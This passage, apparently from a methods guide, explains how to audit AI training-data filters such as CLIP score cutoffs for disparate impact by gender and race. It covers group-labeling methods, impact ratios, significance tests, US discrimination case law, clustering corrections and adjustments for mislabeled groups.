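| Caption does not | 130 of 800 pass (16%) | 180 of 800 pass (23%) |
| All images | 250 of 1,000 pass (25%) | 280 of 1,000 pass (28%) |

An auditor using keywords would have only the top row and would conclude that the filter favors women, while one using images would have the bottom row and would conclude that it slightly favors men. The bottom row is the one to use if the concern is which pictures of people end up in the training set.

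Comparing one keyword with another is better than comparing a keyword with the whole pool, because both groups then consist mostly of English captions with at least some descriptive content, but it does not remove the problem. CLIP gives higher scores to captions that describe what the picture shows, and some identities are easier to see than others. For example, a photo that plainly shows a woman usually cannot show that she is bisexual. A low pass rate for "bisexual" might therefore mean that CLIP has learned a prejudice, or only that the word has little to match in the image, and the keyword audit cannot show which.

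An aesthetic predictor that reads only the image avoids this problem, because the caption used to assign the label has no effect on the score. But the images with "woman" in the caption are still not a random sample of images of women. "Portrait of a Woman" is a common title for a painting, while a holiday snapshot is more likely to be captioned with a name or not at all. LAION's CLIP filter had also already removed most of the badly captioned pictures of women from the pool.

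The text blocklist that Dodge and colleagues studied includes the word "sex", and several of the documents it removed were about same-sex relationships. This is evidence that the filter removes pages that discuss gay people, but it doesn't measure the rate at which the filter removes pages written by gay people.

### Guessing from the picture

Labeling the image directly relies on the person's appearance instead of the caption. The simplest option is a commercial face classifier such as Amazon's Rekognition, which Hong's team used. It assigns each face an age range and a gender, which can only be male or female. Earlier research has found that such tools make more mistakes for some groups than for others. Coverage is also low, since Hong's team could use only about 11% of their sampled images.

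As a check, Hong and colleagues built a second labeler from the Chicago Face Database, which has photos of 597 people who reported their own gender and race. They cropped each web image to the face, used CLIP to turn it into an embedding, and compared it with the faces in the database. They then assigned the most common gender among the seven most similar faces and the most common race among the five most similar.

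They tested this on 160 held-out photos from the database. Gender was right every time and race was right 90.6% of the time, but race was right for only 65% of Latino women. If the 160 photos were split evenly among eight combinations of race and gender, 65% is 13 of 20 photos, and with so few photos the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Accuracy is probably lower on web photos than on a tidy research database, because web photos have hats, shadows and odd angles.

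The team then kept only the web faces for which all seven neighbors had the same gender. This left 5,514 of about 11,000 faces, and the labels matched Rekognition's for 95.4% of them. When the two disagreed, a human reader agreed more often with the neighbor method. The excluded faces presumably belong to people who look less typical of either gender, so we can infer little about them from the high agreement rate.

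The method is also partly circular, because CLIP supplies both the labels and the filter's scores. Hong's team acknowledge this and describe the labels as showing how CLIP associates faces with groups, which suits an audit of a CLIP filter better than a census. Both methods found the higher pass rate for men, which lends the result some support, but they used the same images and face detector, so they are not independent confirmations.

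The largest effort so far is Girrbach and colleagues' annotation of LAION-400M, which labels individual people rather than whole images and does not require a visible face. A standard object detector drew about 277 million boxes around people. The team discarded any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size, which left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images. In a human check of 200 images, 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box.

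For gender, three vision-language models labeled three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all with a unanimous label, and used most of them to train a smaller classifier that could process the whole dataset. The classifier scored 97.2% on boxes held back from training. That score is somewhat inflated, because boxes on which three models agree are easier to classify. On two outside datasets with human labels, it scored 95% and 90%, and the team thinks mistakes in the human labels explain much of the lower score.

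The race classifier was built similarly, with seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. To enter its training data, a box needed the same label from all three models and a matching keyword in the caption. Captions therefore influenced the classifier indirectly, and it learned from people who fit a stereotype closely enough for all three models to agree. It was right about 87% of the time on held-out boxes of the same kind.

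A second test used 648 images that two people labeled by hand. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The classifier and the humans agreed on race with a kappa of 0.638, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two humans agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654. A better classifier would not help much here, because people disagree about race when they look at the same photo. For gender, the classifier and the humans never confused male with female, though the classifier sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

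The classifier labeled more than half of the boxes "unclear" on race. In an employment case, this much missing data would be a serious weakness. In a filter audit, using "unclear" may be more honest than forcing an answer, but the missing labels are not spread evenly. In testing, the classifier wrongly labeled white people "unclear" more often than it did people in other groups.

The categories also don't fully match those in the Guidelines. They include none for American Indians, and the Guidelines don't list Middle Eastern people separately. Merging the three Asian categories into one fits the law better and removes the most common confusion in the test data, between East and Southeast Asian people.

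LAION-400M contains only pairs that already passed a CLIP filter, so nobody can calculate a CLIP pass rate from these annotations. They are well suited to testing later filters. For example, an auditor could run LAION's aesthetic predictor over the labeled images and compare the shares of images of men and of women that score above each cutoff, without using the captions to assign gender. To audit a CLIP filter, the auditor would have to run the classifiers on an unfiltered pool such as DataComp's. Girrbach's team shares the gender and race labels and the classifiers only with researchers who request them and accept terms of use, because the same tools could be used for surveillance.

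All of these methods measure perceived identity. Perceived gender is arguably the right label for studying what an image generator will learn about women's appearance, because the generator learns from pixels and captions and never learns how anyone identifies. But perceived identity is only a proxy for studying how a filter treats people who are women, Latino, or nonbinary. It fails completely for nonbinary people because none of these classifiers has a category for them.

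### Guessing who wrote a text

A page of text contains no faces to classify, and its author may not belong to any of the groups it mentions. Dodge and colleagues considered determining authors' identities infeasible and ethically questionable, so they classified pages by dialect instead. They used a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, linked to US census figures on race and ethnicity. The model estimates the probability that a page's English is African American, Hispanic-aligned, White-aligned or something else, and they assigned each page to the most likely category.

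This is useful for testing whether a filter penalizes a way of writing. It is a weak guide to authors' race, because many Black authors write in standard English, especially on business pages, and the model was trained on tweets.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to using self-identification. The team collected 10.3 million websites that have a page about their creator and paired each of these pages with another page from the same site. They trained a language model to find statements like "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother", because a search for role words would also have picked up mentions of other people, such as customers. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of true roles it finds with the share of its finds that are right, was 0.898 out of 1. It found at least one role on 77.7% of the pages by individuals. The team also tagged places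 and labeled 63.2% of the sites with the country each mentioned most often. They estimate that 91.0% of these labels are right.

They did not try to label race or gender, because people seldom state either on such pages and the risk of mislabeling was high. Self-description is the most trustworthy source for what people choose to say, but its central difficulty is that they tend to leave out what an employment test needs. About three-quarters of the sites belong to organizations, which have no race or gender. A country label shows roughly where a site is based, which may differ from its author's national origin, the category that Title VII protects.

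### Choosing a method

The safest approach is to choose the question first and then the label that fits it best. Someone should then check the labels by hand in separate random samples of kept and removed items. A label that is wrong 10% of the time in both groups distorts the impact ratio much less than one that is wrong 5% of the time among kept items and 20% among removed ones. Such uneven errors are likely when labels come from captions and the filter uses CLIP scores, because bad captions cause both wrong labels and low scores. The error rates found by hand can also be used to correct the impact ratio.

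| Question | Suitable label | Measured accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a filter drop captions or pages that mention a group? | Keyword patterns | Varies by word, so read a sample for each | Does not show who is pictured or who wrote the text |
| Does a CLIP filter drop images of women more than images of men? | Face or person classifier, run on the unfiltered pool | Gender: 90% to 97% for the person classifier | Perceived and binary gender only |
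| Does a later filter, such as an aesthetic predictor, favor one gender? | LAION-400M person annotations | Same as above | The pool has already passed a CLIP filter |
| Does an image filter treat racial groups differently? | Person classifier, with the Asian categories merged | About 87% before merging | Over half of the people are "unclear", and humans often disagree |
| Does a text filter penalize a dialect? | Dialect model | Uncertain on web pages, because it learned from tweets | Dialect is a poor stand-in for race |
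| Does a text filter favor some occupations or countries? | Authors' self-descriptions | Roles: F1 of 0.898; countries: 91% | Covers only sites with an "about" page, and leaves out race and gender |

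## Calculating the ratio and testing whether it could be chance

Once an auditor has chosen a pool, an outcome and a way of labeling groups, calculating the ratio requires only the number of items each group has in the pool and the number the filter keeps from each. Hong and colleagues report these counts for gender in their CLIP filter audit. The filter kept 608 of the 2,444 images that their neighbor method labeled female and 847 of the 3,070 that it labeled male.

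### The ratio, the z-test and the interval

Let n₁ be the number of items in the group of interest and k₁ the number that the filter keeps. Let n₂ and k₂ be the same counts for the comparison group. The pass rates are p₁ = k₁ / n₁ and p₂ = k₂ / n₂, and the impact ratio is R = p₁ / p₂. For the gender counts:

p₁ = 608 / 2,444 = 24.9%

p₂ = 847 / 3,070 = 27.6%

R = 0.249 / 0.276 = 0.90

The filter therefore meets the four-fifths rule. To find out whether chance could explain the remaining gap, the auditor can use a two-proportion z-test. It starts from the assumption that both groups have the same underlying pass rate, and estimates that rate by pooling them:

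p = (608 + 847) / (2,444 + 3,070) = 26.4%

Two samples with the same underlying rate will still differ a little. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of that difference, and z is the observed gap measured in standard errors:

SE = √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)] = 0.01195

z = (p₂ − p₁) / SE = 0.02712 / 0.01195 = 2.27

If the underlying rates were equal, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would turn up about 2.3% of the time. This figure is the p-value. By convention a result is statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96, so the gender gap qualifies. (The chi-squared test, which courts also use, gives the same p-value for two groups because its statistic is z squared.)

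A filter with a fixed model and a fixed cutoff gives the same answer every time, so the chance comes from the sample. Hong's team labeled faces in 100,000 images out of 12.8 million, and a different 100,000 would have given slightly different pass rates. If an auditor scores and labels the entire pool, the gap in that pool is exact, and a significance test only helps to judge whether the gap would recur in another crawl of the web.

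A confidence interval is more informative than a z-score because it gives the range of ratios that fit the data. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio:

SE(ln R) = √(1/k₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/k₂ − 1/n₂) = 0.0457

95% interval = R × e^(±1.96 × 0.0457) = 0.82 to 0.99

The whole interval lies between 0.8 and 1. Taken at face value, this means the filter meets the four-fifths rule but passes the two sets of images at different rates.

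If the images labeled female had passed at the male rate, the filter would have kept about 674 of them, 66 more than it did. At the same rates, the filter would remove about 8.5 million extra images of women from DataComp's full pool of 12.8 billion pairs.

Some audits publish each group's share before and after filtering but not its pass rate. These shares are enough to calculate the impact ratio, because a filter multiplies each group's count by its pass rate. When Hong's team used Amazon's labels for all of the roughly 11,000 single-face images, male images outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before the filter and by 63.9% after it. The impact ratio for women is therefore 1.421 / 1.639 = 0.87. The 3.8-point gap in pass rates gives a z of about 4.4, nearly twice the earlier figure, because the gap is wider and the sample is twice as large.

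### When to use Fisher's exact test

The z-test relies on a bell-curve approximation that works badly for small counts. A common rule is to work out how many items of each group the filter would keep and remove if the pass rates were equal, and to switch to Fisher's exact test if any of those four numbers is below five. Fisher's test takes the totals as given and counts combinations. If a filter keeps K of N items, the probability that exactly k of them come from the first group is

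P(k) = C(n₁, k) × C(n₂, K − k) / C(N, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The auditor adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the real one.

Raghavan and Kim describe a small firm that hired three of ten men and two of ten women. The probability that exactly two of the five hires would be women by chance is 45 × 120 / 15,504, or 0.35. Adding the probabilities for one woman and for none gives 0.50, so women would get two or fewer of the five jobs half the time by chance alone. In a firm this size, a shortfall of women would be significant only if all five hires were men. Hiring four men and one woman would not be significant, even though the impact ratio would be 0.25.

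The larger firm hired 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, which gives a z of 1.63. That is stronger evidence than the small firm's, but it is also below the 1.96 needed for significance. At the same hiring rates, the gap would become significant with about 145 applicants of each sex.

The choice of test matters in real cases too. In 2003, 6 of 529 Black police employees and 3 of 1,260 white ones tested positive for cocaine, according to the First Circuit's opinion in *Jones v. City of Boston*. If the rates had been equal, the expected number of Black employees among the nine positives would have been only 2.7. The probability of six or more is 0.7% by the z formula and 2.3% by Fisher's test. An auditor of a strict filter will see counts this small whenever a keyword is rare.

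### When the ratio and the significance test disagree

The legal benchmark for statistical significance comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case about grand jury selection in a Texas county. The county's population was 79.1% Mexican American, but only 39% of the people summoned for grand juries over 11 years were. The Court said that in large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" makes chance a suspect explanation. Statisticians usually call these "standard deviations" standard errors, and the number of them is the z-score. The First Circuit later noted that any gap meeting the Court's test must exceed two standard deviations. Most federal courts have settled on a threshold at or near 1.96.

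The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) applied the same method to hiring. The Missouri school district had hired 405 teachers over two years, and 15 of them (3.7%) were Black. To compare a group's share of the n people selected with an outside benchmark q, the formula is

z = (expected − observed) / √[nq(1 − q)]

where the expected number is nq. In the city and county of St. Louis together, 15.4% of teachers were Black, so the district should have hired about 62 Black teachers, and z is 6.5. The school district wanted to leave out the city, which had a policy of maintaining a 50% Black teaching staff. In the rest of the county the figure was 5.7%, the expected number is 23, and z is 1.7. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide on the right comparison. The choice of pool had a far larger effect on the result than any statistical refinement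 could.

In a footnote to his dissent, Justice Stevens added that one of his law clerks had calculated only about a 5% likelihood of so large a gap arising by chance, even with the 5.7% benchmark. A z of 1.7 gives roughly 4% if only a shortage of Black teachers counts as extreme (a one-tailed test) and 8% if a surplus counts too (a two-tailed test), so only the one-tailed result is below 5%. A filter could favor either group, so a two-tailed test is the safer choice for an audit, and the auditor should choose it before seeing the data.

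Courts have relied less on the four-fifths rule. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a case about a bank teller's promotions, the Supreme Court called it a "rule of thumb" and noted technical criticism of it. Raghavan and Kim, who quote the remark, say courts weigh the size of a gap and its significance together, without a fixed formula.

The four-fifths rule and the significance test conflicted most sharply in the Boston drug testing case, where the ratio of pass rates was 0.99 but z was 7.14. The police department argued that a statistically significant gap should count only if it was also practically significant, meaning large enough to matter, and proposed the four-fifths rule as the measure. The argument has some force. In the First Circuit's own example, a coin lands on tails in 50.1% of a million flips, and the deviation is statistically significant but amounts to one flip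 in a thousand. The court also accepted that the EEOC's guidelines treat practical significance as relevant, and that very small gaps are unlikely to come from hidden intent.

The court still rejected the requirement because no generally accepted test of practical significance exists and the importance of a gap depends on what is at stake. For example, a small increase in a drug's mild side effects may be tolerable when the same increase in deaths is not. The court also thought that two other features of the law would screen out most trivial claims. Proving that a small gap is statistically significant usually takes a large sample, which claimants often lack. Later in a case, the claimant may also have to prove that an alternative would do less harm, which is difficult when the original gap is small. The Boston case reached that stage. According to Mealey's (2017), a legal news service, the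 department showed that the hair test was job related, but the appeals court found that a fact finder could still conclude that a less harmful alternative was available.

Other courts have given more weight to the size of the gap. The First Circuit cites *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), in which a different appeals court found no disparate impact because the gap, though statistically significant, was "of limited magnitude".

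The First Circuit's reasoning is convincing for a police department, but the first of its two safeguards relies on large samples being scarce, and auditors of web datasets nearly always have them. These auditors need some standard of practical significance, even a rough one like the four-fifths rule, or they will report almost every gap as a finding.

### What changes with a million items

In hiring research, even minor differences in selection rates become statistically significant with only a few thousand people. In *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023) studied 2,501 job applicants and chose to report impact ratios for this reason. Their sample had about 915 white and 708 Black applicants, so selection rates of 60% and 55%, a ratio of 0.92, would have been significantly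 different.

With a million items in each group, pass rates of 30.0% and 29.7% give a z-score of 4.6. The impact ratio is 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.986 to 0.994. The gap is almost certainly real but probably too small to matter. The table shows how quickly the smallest statistically significant gap shrinks as the groups grow, assuming that they are the same size and one passes at 30%.

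| Items in each group | Smallest significant gap | Impact ratio at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 percentage points | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 points | 0.96 |
| 1 million | 0.13 points | 0.996 |
| 100 million | 0.013 points | 0.9996 |

At this pass rate, a ratio of exactly 0.8 becomes statistically significant at about 420 items per group. A filter can therefore fail the four-fifths rule without a significant gap between groups in a smaller sample, or pass it despite a significant gap in a larger one.

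A strict filter needs a much larger sample before the same ratio becomes statistically significant. If one group passes at 0.05% and the other at 0.04%, the ratio is again 0.8, but the gap becomes significant only at about 346,000 items per group. Raghavan and Kim point out that a difference of a given number of percentage points is easier to detect when pass rates are near zero. A given ratio is harder to detect at those rates, because the precision of the ratio depends mainly on how many items the filter keeps, and a strict filter keeps few.

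Ratios for rare groups remain uncertain even in a dataset of a billion images. Taylor and colleagues started with about 1.2 billion images and found only 26 in the 6.5+ set whose captions matched "Latino" and its variants. When a filter keeps a tiny share of each group's items, the standard error of the log ratio is about √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂), where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of items kept from the two groups. With 26 kept items in one group, the standard error is at least 0.196. Even at that minimum, the 95% interval extends by a factor of about 1.47 in each direction, so a measured ratio of 0.80 would have an interval from 0.54 to 1.17, which includes both a severe disparity and an advantage for the group.

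The intervals are even wider for other groups. The 6.5+ set has nine captions that match "transgender", for a factor of 1.9, and two that match "bisexual", for a factor of 4, although an approximation based on two items is barely usable. No caption matches "nonbinary", but whether that is evidence of a disparity depends on how many captions in the larger set contain the word. The 6.5 cutoff keeps about 0.05% of that set, so 1,000 such captions would yield half a kept image on average, and a count of zero would be unremarkable. Zero would be surprising at the 5% level only if the larger set had at least about 5,800 of them.

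### Testing many keywords at once

An auditor who tests 22 keywords at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm (22 × 0.05 = 1.1) even if the filter treats every keyword alike. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²² = 68%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 22 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.23%, which means a z above about 3.05. The gender result, with a z of 2.27, would not be significant if it were one of 22 comparisons. There is a reasonable case for judging it on its own, because gender is an obvious thing to test and a second set of labels showed a difference in the same direction, but the case is stronger when the auditor has written down the main comparisons in advance.

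The number of comparisons can grow unnoticed. Comparing 22 keywords in pairs takes 231 tests, which would produce about a dozen false alarms. Hong's team also tested combinations, such as captions that mention both an ethnic group and a gender, and included any combination with at least ten captions. If five out of ten captions pass, the 95% interval for the pass rate runs from 19% to 81%, so the smallest combinations provide almost no information.

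Another of their analyses is open to the same objection. For each common word, they compared captions that also mention a woman with captions that also mention a man, and plotted the 20 words with the widest gap in each direction. Captions containing "queen" or "valentines" passed the filter more often when they mentioned a woman, and those containing "technology", "career" or "texas" passed more often when they mentioned a man. But a word needed only 100 captions to be included. With 50 captions of each kind and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error of the gap would be 10 percentage points, and a gap of 20 points or more would appear by chance for about one word in 20. Selecting the widest gaps from a long list makes these chance results more likely to be included. Some of the words probably reflect real stereotypes, but the ranking alone is weak evidence for any particular word.

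With web data, an auditor can do better than setting a stricter threshold by searching for striking words in one half of the captions and then testing only those words in the other half. Splitting 12.8 million captions this way loses very little statistical power.

### Images from the same website

The formulas so far treat each image as a separate piece of evidence. But images from one website tend to share a caption style, so they tend to pass or fail together. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

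D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of images per website, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how similar images from the same website are in whether they pass. It is 0 if the website makes no difference and 1 if each website's images either all pass or all fail. The corrected z is z / √D, and n images carry about as much information as n / D independent ones.

Because websites vary enormously in size, their ordinary average size understates the problem. The auditor should instead divide the sum of the squared website sizes by the total number of images, which gives large sites more weight.

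It takes very little clustering to erase the gender result. A z of 2.27 drops below 1.96 once D exceeds 1.34. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten large websites supplied 100 each of the 5,514 images and that every other image came from a site of its own. The ordinary average is 1.2 images per site, but the weighted figure is

m = (10 × 100² + 4,514 × 1²) / 5,514 = 19

If ρ is 0.05, then D = 1 + 18 × 0.05 = 1.9, and z falls to 2.27 / √1.9 = 1.65. The interval for the impact ratio widens from 0.82–0.99 to 0.80–1.02. A ρ of 0.02 would be just enough to make the result insignificant.

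The formula can exaggerate the correction when two groups share the same websites. Good captions on a site raise the pass rates of its images of both men and women, so much of the effect cancels out in the comparison, unless the site shows mostly one gender, as a women's clothing shop does. The cluster bootstrap handles both cases. The auditor draws websites at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, takes all the images from each one, and recalculates the ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios forms the interval. The method needs many websites and becomes unreliable if a few dominate the data.

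Domination by a few sites is a concern in LAION's data, where 25 websites supply about 36% of the 4.5+ set. Even if those 25 were equal in size, the weighted m would be over six million. With a ρ of only 0.001, the 1.2 billion images would then give an auditor about as much information as 190,000 independent ones.

The same arithmetic answers the Boston police department's objection about employees who took the drug test in several years. The First Circuit noted in a footnote that a full answer would depend partly on how well a person's result in one year predicts the next, which is roughly what ρ measures. The data covered eight years, so if each person took the test once a year, m was at most 8. Even if everyone had received the same result every time, D would have been at most 8 and z would have fallen only to about 2.5, so the department would still have lost this point.

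### Converting PMI to an impact ratio

For a word and the set of kept images, the pointwise mutual information that Taylor and colleagues report is

PMI = log [P(word and kept) / (P(word) × P(kept))]

P(word and kept) divided by P(word) is the share of captions with that word that the filter keeps, in other words their pass rate. So

PMI = log (pass rate for the word / pass rate for the whole pool)

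Reversing the logarithm gives the ratio to the pool average, and subtracting one PMI from another gives the impact ratio between two words:

pass rate for the word / pass rate for the pool = b^PMI

R = b^(PMI₁ − PMI₂)

where b is the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms (base e, about 2.718) and base 2 are both common for PMI, and the choice makes a considerable difference. The table converts the PMI of −0.95 that Taylor and colleagues report for both "white" and "Latino". The intervals allow for the number of kept images but not for clustering by website.

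| | Base e | Base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate relative to the pool average | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 95% interval for "white" (9,617 kept) | 0.38 to 0.39 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| 95% interval for "Latino" (26 kept) | 0.26 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.76 |
| Difference in PMI equivalent to a ratio of 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Implied "Latino" captions in the 4.5+ set | About 130,000 | About 96,000 |

Anyone with the dataset's metadata can use the last row to check the base by counting the captions that match "Latino" and seeing which figure is closer.

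Under either base, captions containing either word pass at well below four-fifths of the pool average, and for "Latino" this holds across the whole interval despite the tiny count. Captions that mention women have the highest pass rate in this audit, above the pool average, so using them as the comparison group would make the ratios even lower.

The two words have an impact ratio of exactly 1 when compared with each other, since equal PMIs cancel whatever the base. But with 26 images, the interval for that ratio runs from 0.68 to 1.47, so a disparity large enough to fail the four-fifths rule remains possible in either direction. Even an equal ratio would be weak evidence about people, because "white" in a caption often describes an object.

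### Reading the two results together

In the table below, "significant" means significant after any correction for multiple tests and clustering, and the ratio counts the rarer outcome.

| Impact ratio | Significant? | Interpretation | What to do next | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Yes | A large gap that chance is unlikely to explain | Check the group labels, then ask whether the filter is justified and whether a fairer one exists | "Latino" captions against the pool average: 0.39 or 0.52, before any correction for clustering |
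| Below 0.8 | No | Possibly a large gap, but too little data to tell | Report the interval and collect more items; do not clear the filter | Raghavan and Kim's larger firm: 0.67, z = 1.63 |
| 0.8 or above | Yes | A real gap of modest or trivial size | Report the gap in percentage points and the number of items lost, and judge whether that loss matters | Gender in Hong's audit, treating images as independent: 0.90, z = 2.27 |
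| 0.8 or above | No | No gap detected | Look at the lower end of the interval; if it is below 0.8, the data cannot rule out a large gap | The same gender result with the illustrative clustering: 0.90, z = 1.65, interval 0.80 to 1.02 |

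## Correcting the result for wrong and missing group labels

The calculations so far assume that every group label is correct. Some labels are wrong, and the errors can move an impact ratio across the 0.8 threshold. An auditor who knows how often the labels are wrong can sometimes correct the ratio, but the simplest correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the filter's decision. Errors in labels taken from captions usually are related to it.

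### How wrong labels mix the groups

If some of the images labeled as one group really show another, the pass rate for that label is a blend of both groups' rates. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true pass rates of the group of interest and the comparison group, and let c₁ and c₂ be the share of each group's labels that are correct. The observed pass rates are

q₁ = c₁p₁ + (1 − c₁)p₂

q₂ = c₂p₂ + (1 − c₂)p₁

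Suppose a filter keeps 30% of the comparison group's images and 21% of the other group's, so the true impact ratio is 0.70. If 95% of the comparison group's labels are correct but only 60% of the other group's are, then

q₁ = 0.60 × 0.21 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.246

q₂ = 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.21 = 0.2955

observed ratio = 0.246 / 0.2955 = 0.83

A filter that fails the four-fifths rule can pass an audit that uses wrong group labels. A larger sample does not fix this, because the estimate converges to the selection rate for people who were given the label, which can differ from the rate for people who belong to the group. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows this for race labels guessed from surnames.

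To recover the true rates, subtract one equation from the other:

p₂ − p₁ = (q₂ − q₁) / (c₁ + c₂ − 1) = 0.0495 / 0.55 = 0.09

p₁ = q₁ − (1 − c₁) × 0.09 = 0.21

p₂ = q₂ + (1 − c₂) × 0.09 = 0.30

With three or more groups, the shares form a matrix with a row for each label and a column for each true group, and the auditor inverts this matrix to correct the result. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) derives the same kind of mixing for regressions that use guessed race, and finds that it pulls estimated gaps toward the majority group even when the labels are accurate overall.

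High accuracy is misleading here because c₁ is the share of the labels that are correct, which depends on how common the group is. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of each group correctly, and 100 of 1,000 images show the smaller group. The classifier finds 90 of those 100 but also gives the same label to 90 of the other 900, so only half of its labels for the smaller group are correct. With the same true pass rates as before, the observed ratio would be 0.85 instead of 0.70.

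The correction also magnifies any uncertainty, because it divides by c₁ + c₂ − 1. If the 60% figure came from checking 100 labels by hand, the true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, and the corrected ratio from 0.64 to 0.74, which still fails the four-fifths rule. But when c₁ and c₂ add up to barely more than 1, the labels contain almost no information about the groups, and the corrected rates are close to meaningless.

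### When errors depend on the filter's decision

The correction assumes that, within each true group, the filter keeps mislabeled images as often as correctly labeled ones:

P(kept | true group, label) = P(kept | true group)

Captions break this assumption when the filter uses CLIP, because one bad caption can spoil both the label and the score.

In this invented example, labeling errors create a false disparity. A pool has 1,000 images of women and 1,000 of men, and the filter keeps 300 of each. A gift shop captioned 200 of the photos of women "Gifts for men". The filter keeps only 20 of these 200 because the caption doesn't match the picture, and a keyword search labels all 200 as men. Every other label is correct.

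| Group | Images | Kept | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, true | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Men, true | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Labeled as women | 800 | 280 | 35% |
| Labeled as men | 1,200 | 320 | 26.7% |

The observed impact ratio for men is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule even though the filter treats men and women identically. The correction makes this apparent disparity larger. All of the labels for women and 83% of those for men are correct, so the formula gives pass rates of 35% for women and 25% for men, and the ratio falls to 0.71.

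When labels are better than guesswork and their errors are unrelated to the decision, mixing up two groups can only shrink the measured gap between them. An auditor who finds a disparity despite such errors could then argue that the real one must be larger. That argument is unsafe with caption labels. Xin and colleagues found that errors could shrink or inflate measured disparities in auto insurance premiums in North Carolina, because both the errors in guessed race and the premiums varied with the makeup of each neighborhood.

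### Using probabilities instead of labels

Most of the research on this problem comes from lending. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname and updates it using the makeup of the neighborhood, giving a probability for each race. The simplest approach is then to assign people to a group if their probability for it is above a threshold, and drop everyone else.

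Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, show how badly thresholding can distort the measured disparity between groups. Their examples have two neighborhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The auditor knows only where people live, so thresholding puts everyone in the rich neighborhood in group A and everyone in the poor one in group B.

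In the first example, the lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one. In the second, it approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighborhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. The table lists the approval rate for A, the approval rate for B, and the ratio of B to A.

| Method | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| True group | 70%, 30%: ratio 0.43 | 55%, 45%: ratio 0.82 |
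| Threshold | 100%, 0%: ratio 0 | 73%, 27%: ratio 0.37 |
| Weighting | 70%, 30%: ratio 0.43 | 59%, 41%: ratio 0.69 |
| Inverting the mixing formula | 175%, −75%: impossible | 108%, −8%: impossible |

The second lender passes the four-fifths rule, but thresholding makes it appear to fail badly. The same error could happen with images if an auditor guessed gender from the website and the sites that mostly show women also had unusually good captions.

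Weighting, which Chen and colleagues propose, counts each person fractionally. Someone with a 70% probability of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B:

estimated pass rate for A = (sum of A-probabilities among kept items) / (sum of A-probabilities among all items)

This is accurate if people with the same proxy information (here, the same neighborhood) have the same chance of approval regardless of group. That holds for the first lender but not the second. On about 17 million real mortgage applications, with location as the only proxy, thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased both the overstatement and the share of applicants left out, which went from 6.5% to 63%.

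Data filters are arguably easier to audit than lenders. Chen and colleagues point out that the condition for weighting holds automatically when the proxy includes everything the decision was based on. A loan officer may know things that the auditor never sees, but a filter's decision depends entirely on the image and caption. An auditor can therefore use the filter's score as an input when estimating each image's group probabilities. The probabilities must then be right on average among kept items and, separately, among removed ones. For example, if the probabilities for the kept images add up to 300 women, about 300 of those images should show women.

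A classifier's probabilities can be wrong when the mix of groups in its training data differs from the mix in the data it labels. Girrbach and colleagues trained their race classifier on about 20,000 images per category, but web images are far from evenly split. Its raw probabilities would therefore probably be too high for rare groups. Lending researchers have a similar problem. In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025), Hispanic people make up about 45% of the Los Angeles area but only 17% of the mortgage applicants studied.

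Fisher and colleagues use regression instead of weighting. They find the group approval rates that best fit everyone's probabilities, which amounts to inverting the mixing formula for a whole population. Among 54,248 applications, the true impact ratio for Black applicants compared with white ones was 0.869. Thresholding and weighting both made the ratio look closer to 1. The typical error was 10.6 percentage points for weighting with standard census figures, and 2.2 points for regression with figures adjusted for applicants' incomes.

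This is a big improvement, but the test favored the method. The mortgage records contain no surnames, so the researchers generated them at random from each applicant's recorded race. This meant surnames could affect approval only through race, as their method assumes. When they simulated an outcome that also depended directly on location, regression became less accurate than the cruder methods once location's effect was large enough. The impossible rates in the table have the same cause.

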